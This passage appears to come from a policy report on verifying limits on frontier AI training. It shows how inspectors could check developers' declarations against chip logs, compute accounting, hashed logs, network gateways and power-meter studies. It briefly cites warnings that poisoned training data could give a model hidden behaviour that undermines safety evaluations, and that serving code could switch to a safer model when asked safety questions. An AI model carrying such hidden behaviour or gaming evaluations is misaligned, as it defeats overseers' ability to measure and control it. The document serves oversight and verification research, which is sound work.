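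Tests also saturate, meaning that the best models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If an agreement set a limit of 40 hours, and a researcher believed that her company's newest model had passed it but her manager disagreed, this test could not show who was right. Inspectors could still ask the researcher for a long task that she saw the model complete, then repeat it themselves. A single task can show what the model sometimes does, but it doesn't reliably measure how often the model succeeds.

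Developers can also improve a model without using much more computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 1e21 FLOP. That is one eight-thousandth of the declared run in the example. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

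This estimate covers the development of an idea, not its use in a finished model. Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers usually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Inspectors are more likely to notice those larger experiments. They could also question the researchers, since Scher estimates that plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development.

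Scher's list of possible verification methods includes testing models for capability gains that the declaration doesn't explain. If a new model performed far better than the last one with the same amount of computation and data, inspectors could ask which change made the difference. An honest team would probably have compared versions with and without that change. But Baker and colleagues caution that scaling laws are imprecise, so a modest gain would prove little.

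Scher also proposes that developers regularly submit statements, signed by at least five or so employees from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way or planned. An agreement could have evaluators sign a similar statement that their list of results is complete. Each signer would then have a personal reason to object to an omission, although a developer could still choose five people who didn't know about the omitted results.

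### Repeating an evaluation

Inspectors can check a reported score more directly by retesting the same checkpoint in a trusted facility. The developer would declare the hash of the weights when it ran the original test, and inspectors would confirm that the weights they received had the same hash. They would first repeat the test with the developer's settings, then try their own tasks and allow more tools or attempts. Keeping those tasks secret would prevent the developer from training the model to pass them.

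Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure inspectors test the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and finding tests that measure what matters. A matching hash addresses part of the first problem by showing that inspectors have the checkpoint the developer declared. It doesn't show that this was the developer's strongest model, or the one it went on to use.

Security features in the chips could let a test run with only code both sides had approved, without exposing the weights or the tasks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. The alternative is a physically guarded facility, which raises the same trust problem as re-running the training.

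The tests could also give wrong results. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious training data could give a model hidden behaviour that undermines safety evaluations, and that a developer's code could switch to a safer model when it receives a safety-related question. Inspectors could prevent the switch by running the weights with their own code, but this wouldn't remove hidden behaviour trained into the weights. Even without such tampering, inspectors might get a low score because they had less time or skill than the developer's staff. They should ask the staff for the settings that produced their best result and repeat the test with them. If inspectors still can't match a score that an employee reported, they won't know whether she exaggerated or they missed something.

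Inspectors can repeat tests only on checkpoints that still exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as possible with current methods but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A developer could train a stronger version between two visits, test it and delete it. If it had also left that version's hash out of its declarations, inspectors might learn of it only from someone who remembered the result.

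## Checking answers against chip logs

A developer's computers record much of what its chips do, and inspectors can use those records to check what staff have told them. The records are spread across several systems run by different teams or companies, so inspectors should begin by asking which records exist and who can change them.

### The records and who holds them

A job scheduler is a program that queues computing requests and assigns chips to them. Its records list each job's owner, name, chips, and start and end times, so they are directly relevant to most of the earlier questions about training runs. But the owner chooses the job's name and the scheduler does not check what the job computes, so a researcher could launch a forbidden run under a name like "eval-test-7".

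Telemetry is the data that chips produce about themselves while running, such as their temperature and how busy they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips. However, the counters were built for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware, its lowest-level software, can access them. Software trained on such telemetry has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The users in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users trying to disguise their work.

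| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | How long it usually lasts | How easily the inspected party could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler records | Developer's cluster team | Owner, chips, start and end of each job | Often years | Easily: an administrator can edit the database |
| Chip telemetry | Developer's monitoring team | How busy each chip was | Often only weeks in full detail | Easily, unless an outsider collects the readings |
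| Cloud billing | Cloud provider and customer | Chip-hours and types of chip rented | Years, as financial records | With difficulty, unless the provider helps |
| Network traffic | Developer or network operator | Size, time and destination of transfers | Summaries for weeks or months, contents rarely | Easily for its own equipment |
| Saved checkpoints | Training team | State of the model at a given time | A few for years, most until storage runs short | Easily deleted, harder to fake convincingly |
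| Approval tickets | Managers and allocation team | Who asked for chips, why, and who agreed | Until the company's deletion policy applies | Fairly easily, but recipients may keep copies |

The retention periods reflect common software settings and habits, because frontier developers publish little about their own. For example, the widely used scheduler Slurm keeps job records until an administrator sets it to delete them, while the monitoring program Prometheus deletes readings after 15 days by default. With that default, inspectors who arrived at the end of the 90-day period in the example would find no detailed readings for the first 75 days. The agreement should set a minimum retention period for each record and treat a missing record as a discrepancy.

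Records of users' requests are harder to keep, because some customers pay for a service that promises not to store them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only a random sample, which inspectors would choose from hashes without seeing the requests. A developer could also delete the sample within days if no discrepancy appeared.

Anyone who alters one record has to make it agree with the others. To hide a job that ran during the week when half its chips were supposedly idle, a developer would have to remove the job from the scheduler, lower the telemetry readings, delete the checkpoints and explain the approval ticket. Different people usually manage these systems, so inspectors could ask each administrator who can edit or delete entries, and whether anyone asked for a change during the quarter.

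### Compute accounting step by step

Inspectors begin by counting the chips and noting when any arrived or left. They then multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtract the declared uses, and examine what remains. Baker and colleagues calculate the chip-hours that a declared run accounts for as

chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

An H100 with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second could do 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour. At 40% utilisation, the declared run of 8e24 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. The earlier figure of 5.5 million, which is the run's chips multiplied by its hours, differs only because the declaration rounds the run's size up to 8e24 FLOP.

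Suppose the developer now declares a different division of the remaining hours, with most going to users.

| Step | Working | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 16,384 chips × 90 days × 24 hours | 35.4 million |
| Declared run | 8e24 ÷ (3.6e18 × 0.4) | −5.6 million |
| Serving users | Declared | −20 million |
| Experiments | Declared | −6 million |
| Idle time and repairs | Declared | −2 million |
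| Remainder | | 1.8 million |

At 40% utilisation, the remaining 1.8 million hours could supply 2.6e24 FLOP, about a quarter of the limit and too little for a forbidden run from scratch. But if the developer had used them to continue training the declared model, the total would be 1.06e25 FLOP, just over the limit. The inspectors therefore need to know what happened to those hours.

Unexplained chip-hours may have an ordinary cause. Chips sit idle between jobs, jobs crash before anyone records them, and teams forget small tests. An inspector could sort the scheduler's records by chip-hours and ask the owners of the largest unexplained jobs what they were for. If the remainder consists of 20,000 small jobs with hundreds of owners, it is unlikely to hide one large run, although a developer could split a run into many short jobs that load each other's checkpoints. A list of which job loaded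 which file would reveal the connection if the storage records had not been falsified.

Much more compute could be hidden in the subtracted figures than in the remainder. A run at the cap would need about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the developer needed only 15 million of the 20 million chip-hours attributed to serving users, the other 5 million plus the remainder would nearly be enough for that run. Using 20 million chip-hours to serve users takes about 9,300 chips on average, but demand varies through the day. If half of those chips were spare for eight hours each night, they would supply 3.3 million chip-hours over the period, or 4.8e24 FLOP. An inspector should ask the engineers who serve users what those chips did at night, then look at telemetry for the same hours.

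Utilisation is another weak point, because it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors assume a high but achievable figure, so that a developer can't hide chip-hours by running its declared work more efficiently than it admits. If inspectors assumed 50%, which training runs commonly reach, the declared run would account for only 4.4 million chip-hours and the remainder would grow to 2.9 million. An honest developer with slow software would then have hours it couldn't explain. The paper suggests that inspectors help such developers improve their software, perhaps with compensation.

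Chip counters may not show whether an interview answer is correct, because they also count repeated operations. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. A counter might therefore show 1e25 operations for a run that needed only 8e24 without the repeats. The inspector should ask the training engineer how much work the software repeated and check the answer against the run's settings.

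A developer whose cluster has several types of chip can hide spare computing time in a subtler way, by misreporting which chips ran which jobs. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. In an hour, the first can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares that it spent an hour doing 100 units of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. In fact it swapped the jobs and finished both in half an hour, which left both servers free for the other half. If asked, an engineer should be able to explain why each job ran on the server less suited to it.

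Inspectors could also limit what chips can do during the unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' text requests but can't efficiently join a large training run. If the 9,300 serving chips worked under such a limit, an error in their declared hours would matter less. The limit may become less effective over time if developers learn to train with less communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a distributed training project whose sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

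### The run that lasted "about three weeks"

The training lead in the earlier example remembered a run of about three weeks, but the declaration lists 28 days. On 8,192 chips, 21 days supply 4.1 million chip-hours, so the run would have needed 54% utilisation to reach 8e24 FLOP, which is believable because 50% is common. Inspectors can't reject either account from arithmetic alone, and the possible combinations of run length and utilisation have very different consequences.

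| Time spent computing | Utilisation | Size of run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 40% | 7.9e24 FLOP | Agrees with the declaration |
| 21 days | 54% | 8e24 FLOP | Size is right, but a week of chip time needs an explanation |
| 21 days | 40% | 5.9e24 FLOP | Run was smaller than declared, and a week of chip time needs an explanation |
| 28 days | 54% | 1.07e25 FLOP | Run exceeded the cap |

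The last combination takes the length from the declaration and the speed from the lead's memory. An inspector who uses the lead's answer only to question the length could miss this combination. She should also ask about speed, using the earlier estimate of 3.3 trillion tokens. Over 28 days the run would process about 120 billion tokens a day, and over 21 days about 160 billion. Engineers watch this rate closely during a run, so they may remember it better than the dates.

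The follow-up questions below separate innocent explanations from a false declaration.

| Innocent explanation | Follow-up question | Record that would support it | Sign of a false declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead misremembered | To the lead: what was the last thing you did on the run, and when? | Checkpoints continue to day 28 | Checkpoints stop near day 21 |
| She left out stoppages | To the on-call engineer: on which days did the run make no progress, and what did its chips do? | Repair tickets and idle chips | The chips were busy with another job |
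| Another team continued the training | To that team's head: which file did your first job load, and when did your last job end? | The file's hash matches the end of the lead's run | The file came from an undeclared run |
| She didn't count an early trial phase | To the infrastructure engineer: which job first used these chips, and what was it testing? | Short test jobs before the main launch | A long job that saved its own model |
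| The run was faster than declared | To the pre-training engineer: how many tokens did it process each day? | Training records show about 160 billion | The chips did undeclared work in the fourth week |

Stoppages might fully explain the discrepancy. If the run stopped for seven days and the developer averaged its 40% over all 28 days, then 21 days at 54% and 28 days at 40% describe the same run. The inspector should ask how the developer calculated the utilisation figure, then check that the chips were idle on the missing days. If the on-call engineer recalls a fault of only four days, that would imply 24 working days at 47%. The lead's memory would then differ from the logs by three days, which is well within what "about three weeks" could mean.

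The number of interruptions is another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites Meta's report of 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the declared run should have had about 110 interruptions in 28 days, or about 80 in 21. Reliability differs between clusters, so a count of 90 would not distinguish between the two durations. But a four-week log with only three restarts would look invented, and the on-call engineers would struggle to describe more failures than the log contains.

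Power readings could test the length of the run independently of both the lead and the logs.

### What makes a log trustworthy

All of these comparisons are weaker if the developer can rewrite the logs after learning what inspectors have asked. A simple defence is for the developer's system to send inspectors a hash every hour, computed from the new log entries and the previous hash. If the developer later changed an entry from January, the hashes from that hour onward would no longer match the log, and inspectors would notice when they examined it in April.

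A hash deposited at one o'clock can confirm what the log contained at that time, but not whether the entries were true. A developer that planned its violation could write a false job name from the start, but it would have to decide on the false story before the run, and everyone whose work touched the job would later need to remember it. A manager who invented a network fault in April to explain a busy week in January couldn't add it to the January log without changing the hash.

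Cloud providers can supply records that the developer does not control. Their billing data already include chip-hours and chip type, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this source as usable now. But each provider sees only its own customers' use, and a developer that owns its data centres may have no provider. A customer could also split a run among several providers. The paper cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8e23 FLOP, could have been divided into 58 jobs of 1e22 FLOP. Inspectors would have to combine the providers' bills to detect such a run. A provider might also collude with the developer, especially if their government ordered the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations on their own chips, so that failing to report would count against the provider.

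Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, would give inspectors a record from outside the developer's systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data centre would pass. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway removes details in which the developer could hide a message, such as the exact timing of packets.
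2. A processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of that signal, so it can check that nothing else leaks out.
4. The developer stores the original data.
5. Inspectors later choose a hash, and the developer must produce data that match it for checking in a secure facility.

If the developer misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. The paper estimates that storing a year of data for a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of the data centre.

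The gateway's inventors have simulated parts of it but built no hardware, and they say specialists should attack it before anyone relies on it. It misses whatever stays inside the building, and it might also miss results hidden in the small random variations of a model's answers. In the paper's worst case, 200,000 chips serving users could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 16,384 chips in the example would take about a month. An interviewer could ask the model's users which version they received and how, because someone at the other end has to reassemble a stolen or hidden model.

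The most ambitious approach would have the chips sign their own records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) developed this approach from proof-of-learning, an early form of the re-running method described in the previous section. Later work often builds on Shavit's proposal.

The chip's firmware would interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and hash the copy. It would store the hash on the chip, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Random timing would keep a developer from swapping in harmless weights just before each copy. The developer would also keep a transcript of the training, recording the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. When inspectors later read a hash from a chip, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. Re-running samples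 of the training could test whether the transcript was genuine.

Inspectors would need to examine only some of the chips, since one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. A simplified version of Shavit's formula, for a run that falls wholly within the inspected period, gives the number of chips to sample:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × t)))

Here p is the chance of detection that inspectors want, q is the share of the developer's chips that took part, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and t is the length of the run in days. With a snapshot every ten days on average and a run of 28 days, a participating chip has a 94% chance of holding at least one snapshot from the run. If the run used half the cluster, inspectors need to sample four chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If it used 1,000 of the cluster's 16,384 chips, they need to sample about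 40.

These figures assume that any snapshot from an undeclared run counts as a violation. If a rule forbids only runs above a cap, snapshots taken before a run passes the cap aren't evidence of a violation, and a run that stopped just past it would leave almost none. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the cap. Regulators could allow for this by setting the cap at half the limit they want to enforce.

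Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 1e25 FLOP worldwide, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, with each inspector examining 1,000 a year. The chip total may already be too low, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023.

The chips would also have to resist owners who try to extract their keys or replace the firmware. Shavit proposes inspecting the sampled chips for physical damage, because most such attacks leave marks. The firmware must also find where each program keeps its weights. Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of two such features.

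As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed both proof-of-training and secure on-chip FLOP counters as needing more research. It cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Inspectors who started work next year would therefore depend mostly on scheduler records, bills and deposited hashes. Interviews could show who is able to falsify those records, but they couldn't replace a secure signature.

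### Chips that nobody declared

Even a perfect log covers only the chips that produce it. A developer could account for all 35.4 million chip-hours in the example while running a forbidden job on 5,000 chips elsewhere. Neither a hash nor a network tap at the declared cluster would reveal those chips. Like Scher and Thiergart, Shavit would track chips from the factory, and would also use each sampled chip's serial number to check that the developer hasn't secretly resold it.

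Interviews can supply leads that are missing from the declared cluster's logs. An inspector could ask researchers which models they have used in the past quarter, then search the logs for the jobs that trained those models. If a researcher describes a new model and no logged job produced it, the developer trained it elsewhere, obtained it from another company or deleted the record. The researcher may not know which, but the person who gave her access to the model should know where its files came from.

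Maintenance staff could say how many chips they removed as faulty and where they sent them. If a technician remembers packing 600 and the repair company received 200, the other 400 left the declared cluster without reaching their stated destination. The earlier questions about rented chips and invoices might also turn up an unfamiliar address, which inspectors could visit to count chips and request logs.

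## Checking answers against power records

A developer can run a job without logging it, but the chips still draw electricity. Inspectors could measure that electricity with their own meter on a supply cable, where the developer's software can't change the reading. If the developer is willing to lie, a power record is therefore better evidence than a chip log, although it contains much less detail.

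Chips also report their own power draw, often about once a second. According to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025), these readings usually fall within a few per cent of those from external meters. But they pass through software on the developer's machines, so they are mainly useful to inspectors for comparison with the external meter.

A trusted meter covers only the cables it is attached to, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the site for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the readings with the site's cooling equipment and the heat it gives off. Inspectors could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their own devices. The owner could open a random sample of the meters to check that they contain only metering equipment.

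### Where to put the meters

Inspectors could meter the whole site, each hall, each rack or server, or each chip. The numbers below are for the 16,384-chip cluster in the example, with eight chips per server.

| Level | Meters needed | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | One or a few | Total electricity, including cooling | Which machines used it |
| Hall | One per hall | Separates a hall that trains models from one that serves users | Which racks were busy |
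| Rack or server | Up to 2,048 | When each group of chips was on, so inspectors can count chip-hours | What the chips computed |
| Chip | 16,384 | Rapid changes in current that differ between kinds of work | What the work was for |

Finer metering reduces error, because inspectors with only site-level readings must estimate and subtract the electricity used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. But Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, whereas precise readings for each chip may require a new component between every chip and its power supply. To count chip-hours, they suggest metering the units that distribute power to the servers and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging.

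Chip-level readings also produce far more data. A site meter that takes two eight-byte readings a second would produce about 125 megabytes in 90 days. A probe used in one of the studies described later takes nearly 200,000 readings a second, which would produce about three terabytes per chip over the same period, or 51 petabytes for the cluster. Inspectors could instead meter every rack and put probes on a random sample of chips.

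Developers may object to the most detailed power readings because these could reveal trade secrets. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions.

### The electricity that the declared run should use

A simple estimate of a run's electricity is

energy = chips × power per chip × load × overhead × hours

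Power per chip is the server's maximum power divided by its number of chips. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100 chips, or 1.275 kW per chip. Load is the share of that maximum that the server actually draws, and overhead covers cooling and other losses in the building. The example assumes 90% load and an overhead factor of 1.2.

| Step | Working | Result |
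|---|---|---|
| Servers at maximum power | 8,192 × 1.275 kW | 10.4 MW |
| Servers at 90% load | 10.4 MW × 0.9 | 9.4 MW |
| Including cooling and losses | 9.4 MW × 1.2 | 11.3 MW |
| Energy over 28 days | 11.3 MW × 672 hours | 7.6 GWh |
| Energy over 21 days | 11.3 MW × 504 hours | 5.7 GWh |

Energy use for the two durations differs by 1.9 GWh, a quarter of the larger figure, so a site meter should be able to distinguish them if the assumptions hold. A total of 5.7 GWh wouldn't prove that the run was shorter, because 28 days at 67.5% load would use the same amount. Inspectors also need daily power readings, which would fall after day 21 if the chips then sat idle for a week, but not if they ran for longer at lower load.

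A chip that spends much of its time moving data can draw close to its maximum power while doing relatively little arithmetic. The example's 90% power load is therefore compatible with its 40% utilisation, and confirming the load with a meter doesn't confirm the utilisation.

Much of the electricity does not reach the AI chips. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* puts the typical draw of a board with eight H100s at 5.6 kW, 55% of the server's maximum. The server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. If the fans run faster in hot weather, the server's draw rises without any extra computation.

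Overhead can mislead inspectors too. With a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same run would draw 10.3 MW, and an inspector who still assumed 1.2 would undercount the running chips by about 680. Cooling engineers can say when the system worked hardest and when they changed it, and inspectors can compare their answers with maintenance and weather records.

Power records may also help with events from before the inspectors arrived. In the earlier example, a manager blamed a network fault for leaving half the cluster idle for a week in January. That half would have drawn about 11.3 MW if busy, or about 2.5 MW if idle, assuming idle servers draw a fifth of their maximum. An idle week would have cut the site's electricity use by roughly 1.5 GWh, and the electricity company's readings could show whether use fell by that much. A supplier owned by the inspected state might falsify the readings, but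 the violation would then need accomplices outside the developer.

### Converting electricity into FLOP

An inspector who wants to check the size of a run has to convert energy into operations. Baker and colleagues propose adding up the chips' power draw over time and multiplying it at each moment by their energy efficiency. Written as an integral, the number of operations between times a and b is

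operations = ∫ₐᵇ P(t) × E(M(t)) dt

P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and E is the number of operations the chips perform per joule (one watt for one second). M(t) stands for the measurements inspectors use to estimate E, such as chip temperature and the number of active chips.

If efficiency were constant, the integral would equal total energy times efficiency. The declared run used 7.6 GWh, or about 2.7e13 joules, so 8e24 FLOP implies 2.9e11 operations per joule, counting all the electricity at the site meter. An inspector can't use that figure to check the declaration, because it comes from the declaration. She needs her own estimate of efficiency. If hers were 25% higher, the same electricity would imply a run at the cap of 1e25 FLOP.

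Efficiency varies with the work, the temperature and the clock speed, which is how many cycles a chip completes each second:

- Calculations with longer numbers use more energy, and so does fetching numbers from distant memory. Some multiplications cost more than others because their values switch more of the chip's transistors.
- Some power leaks away while a chip does nothing useful. The cooling system and the outside temperature also affect how fast the chips can safely run. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1% to 2% over the day.
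- A faster clock increases the number of operations in proportion, but power rises by more, because the chip usually needs a higher voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of number format. Within the 16-bit format common in AI training, the most energy-intensive operations still used twice as much energy as the least intensive. They couldn't control the clock speed on their platform, but they estimate from physics that it could add another factor of about 1.5.

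That twofold range is much wider than the 25% margin between the declared run and the cap. Baker and colleagues hope to narrow it by assuming that operators get as much computation as they can from the available power and cooling. Inspectors might then use an energy reading to calculate how many operations the chips would have performed if they were training, and how many if they were serving users, and ask the developer for results that match one of those numbers. But a developer may legitimately run chips inefficiently, for instance to answer users faster.

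### Detecting that training took place

Training can cause a regular rhythm in the electricity supply. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls together. Chips that serve users also speed up and slow down, but usually without a steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

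Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a program could detect this rhythm in the power readings for a whole facility. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power draw of one. In half of the simulations, one training run used 90% of the AI power and several small runs used the rest. In the other half, a service answering users replaced the large run. The program followed the rhythm even when the rhythm sped up or slowed down, which happens in real runs when a component overheats or a network link is congested.

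When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Hourly readings from an electricity company could help date a run but couldn't show this rhythm.

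A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring because a day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that trained nothing would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over each day, which gave a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Even the most effective evasion they tried, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, escaped detection over a day in only 13% of runs. In nearly all of those runs, watching longer wouldn't have helped. In a small training experiment, this evasion needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held at scale, the example's 28-day run would take about 54 days on the same chips.

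The program can also detect a rhythm unrelated to training. Large batches of evaluations and a chip's own power management can both produce regular cycles. An inspector could ask the cluster manager which scheduled jobs repeat on a fixed cycle and check whether the rhythm disappears when those jobs stop. Some data centres may also smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors should ask the facility's engineers about such equipment and place a second meter between it and the chips.

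Readings from individual chips are more detailed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 1,610 samples of the current supplying one chip, covering 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. The researchers' program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on types of model it had not seen. It had learned from labelled examples of training, so inspectors would need to know that those examples resembled whatever a violator might do.

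In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to detect undeclared work from a chip's power use. The operator declares its permitted work, inspectors record the current while the chip does that work, and a program flags anything that looks different. Kimpson used 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200 chip running a small language model, where the permitted work was generating text, reading users' prompts and standing idle. The program was prepared without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training that the operator had tried to disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

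During 8.8 hours of declared work, the program raised one false alarm. One alarm is too few for a good estimate, but at that rate, probes on all 16,384 chips in the example would raise about 1,900 an hour. Most of the 8.8 hours were idle, and less than half an hour was spent generating text. Kimpson didn't test the program on several chips at once, or on a service with many models and changing demand.

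The results also depend on an honest recording of the permitted work. In one test, the recording left out idle time, and the alarm was then on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that mistake, but they might not notice if the developer ran training during the recording. The program could then miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the program with work they know to be training. Inspectors could also ask the cluster staff separately which jobs were on the chips during the recording.

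An alarm from this program means the chip did something undeclared, which might not be training. The alarm was on almost continuously during scientific and other non-AI calculations. It also sounded throughout a run that discarded every change to its model and so produced no trained model. Only someone who knows what the job produced could explain how it differed from training.

### How much computation a meter could miss

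Detecting training doesn't show how large the run was. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power record cannot rule out. They expressed it as a share of the most work the chip could do in the same period, running continuously on the declared type of arithmetic. A result of 1 would mean a whole chip's worth of work could go unnoticed.

The calculation depends on two limits. Hidden work needs free time on the chip, and it needs energy:

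hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Unexplained energy is the difference between the energy the declared work might honestly have used and the least it could have used. This difference is large because the energy use of honest work varies so much. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use on single A100 chips and assumed a perfect meter. They also assumed that inspectors could confirm by other means that the declared work ran and used the declared number format.

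The table gives the paper's results and applies them to the example. At peak speed, the declared run's 8,192 chips could do 2e25 FLOP in 28 days. The last column is only an illustration, because the measurements come from a different chip and the paper gives no version of the calculation for a whole facility.

| What inspectors know or can do | Hidden work as a share of capacity | In the example |
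|---|---|---|
| They have a trusted meter and a confirmed number format (worst case) | At most 1.16 | 2.3e25 FLOP |
| They also know that hidden work would use the 16-bit format | At most 0.66 | 1.3e25 |
| Actual tests in which honest and dishonest runs used equal energy | At least 0.41 | 8e24 |
| They have the first row's evidence, can re-run the declared work and know the clock speed | At most about 0.34 | 6.7e24 |
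| They also know that hidden work resembles two measured AI workloads and that the chip was active throughout | At most 0.059 | 1.2e24 |

The worst case can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. It is also pessimistic, because it combines the conditions that most favour the violator, which may not be achievable together. In addition, the hidden operations that used the least energy in the measurements were multiplications by zero, which are useless for training. The figure of 0.41 is harder to dismiss because it comes from runs on a real chip, with declared work taking up about a fifth of its capacity.

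The declared run leaves room for only 2e24 FLOP under the cap. Only one of the five results, 0.059, would let inspectors conclude that no hidden work had pushed the total over the cap, and getting that result requires every condition in the table except the 16-bit one. Re-running the declared work is not enough by itself, because the limit stays at about 1 if inspectors don't know the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of reading a chip's clock speed from outside is ready to use. An antenna beside the rack might eventually make this possible.

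The three Kimpson studies are compatible because they use different features of the same electricity supply. The two that detect training rely on patterns over time, which appear whether or not the computation is efficient. The estimate of hidden work relies on the energy each operation uses, which the operator can change and the meter doesn't record. A meter might therefore show that a large run was under way on a given day without showing whether it ended at 8e24 or 1.1e25 FLOP. All three studies are preprints by overlapping authors, and their evidence comes from simulations and single chips. Measurements at a working data centre could raise or lower the detection rates.

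### Which answers power can test

Interview answers about time and scale are the easiest to compare with a power record. The answers below are invented.

| Answer | What the power record could show | What could mislead inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| "The run lasted from 3 to 31 March" | A rise in power on the first date and a fall on the last | Another job may have followed on the same chips |
| "A fault stopped it for four days" | Four days near idle power | A site meter may miss the fall if other chips became busier |
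| "It used half the cluster" | About 11.3 MW for the busy half | Errors in the assumed load or overhead |
| "Those chips only served users" | Whether a training rhythm was present | Regular batch jobs that resemble training |
| "It took 8e24 FLOP" | A wide range of possible sizes | Changes in energy per operation |
| "It was safety research" | Nothing about its purpose | |
| "We used no biology data" | Nothing about the data | |
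| "The model solved 22 of 100 tasks" | Nothing about its ability | |

Power records can reveal a wrong chip count only when the error is large. If an engineer remembered 12,000 chips instead of 8,192, the same estimate would give 16.5 MW instead of 11.3 MW, a difference that an error in the overhead factor would be unlikely to explain. If she remembered 8,500, the expected draw would rise by only 0.4 MW, and inspectors would do better to check the chip logs.

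Inspectors could check the lead's memory of "about three weeks" by using rack meters to see whether the run's chips stayed busy in the fourth week. If the chips fell to idle power, her answer would look more accurate than the declared 28 days. If they stayed busy, inspectors would still have to ask whose job was running, because the lead's run could have ended and another begun. A change in the power pattern on day 21 would support that explanation, but the developer might instead have changed the settings of the same run, and the on-call engineer should know which happened.

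Power records are also a poor guide to reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at tasks would probably use power in much the same way as serving users. In the earlier example, the model stayed under the cap only if those attempts didn't count as training. A meter could confirm that the chips were busy, and might support the developer's claim that they weren't running a large synchronised training job, but inspectors would need the request records to find out whether any user had asked for the output.

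## The order of questions and the treatment of discrepancies

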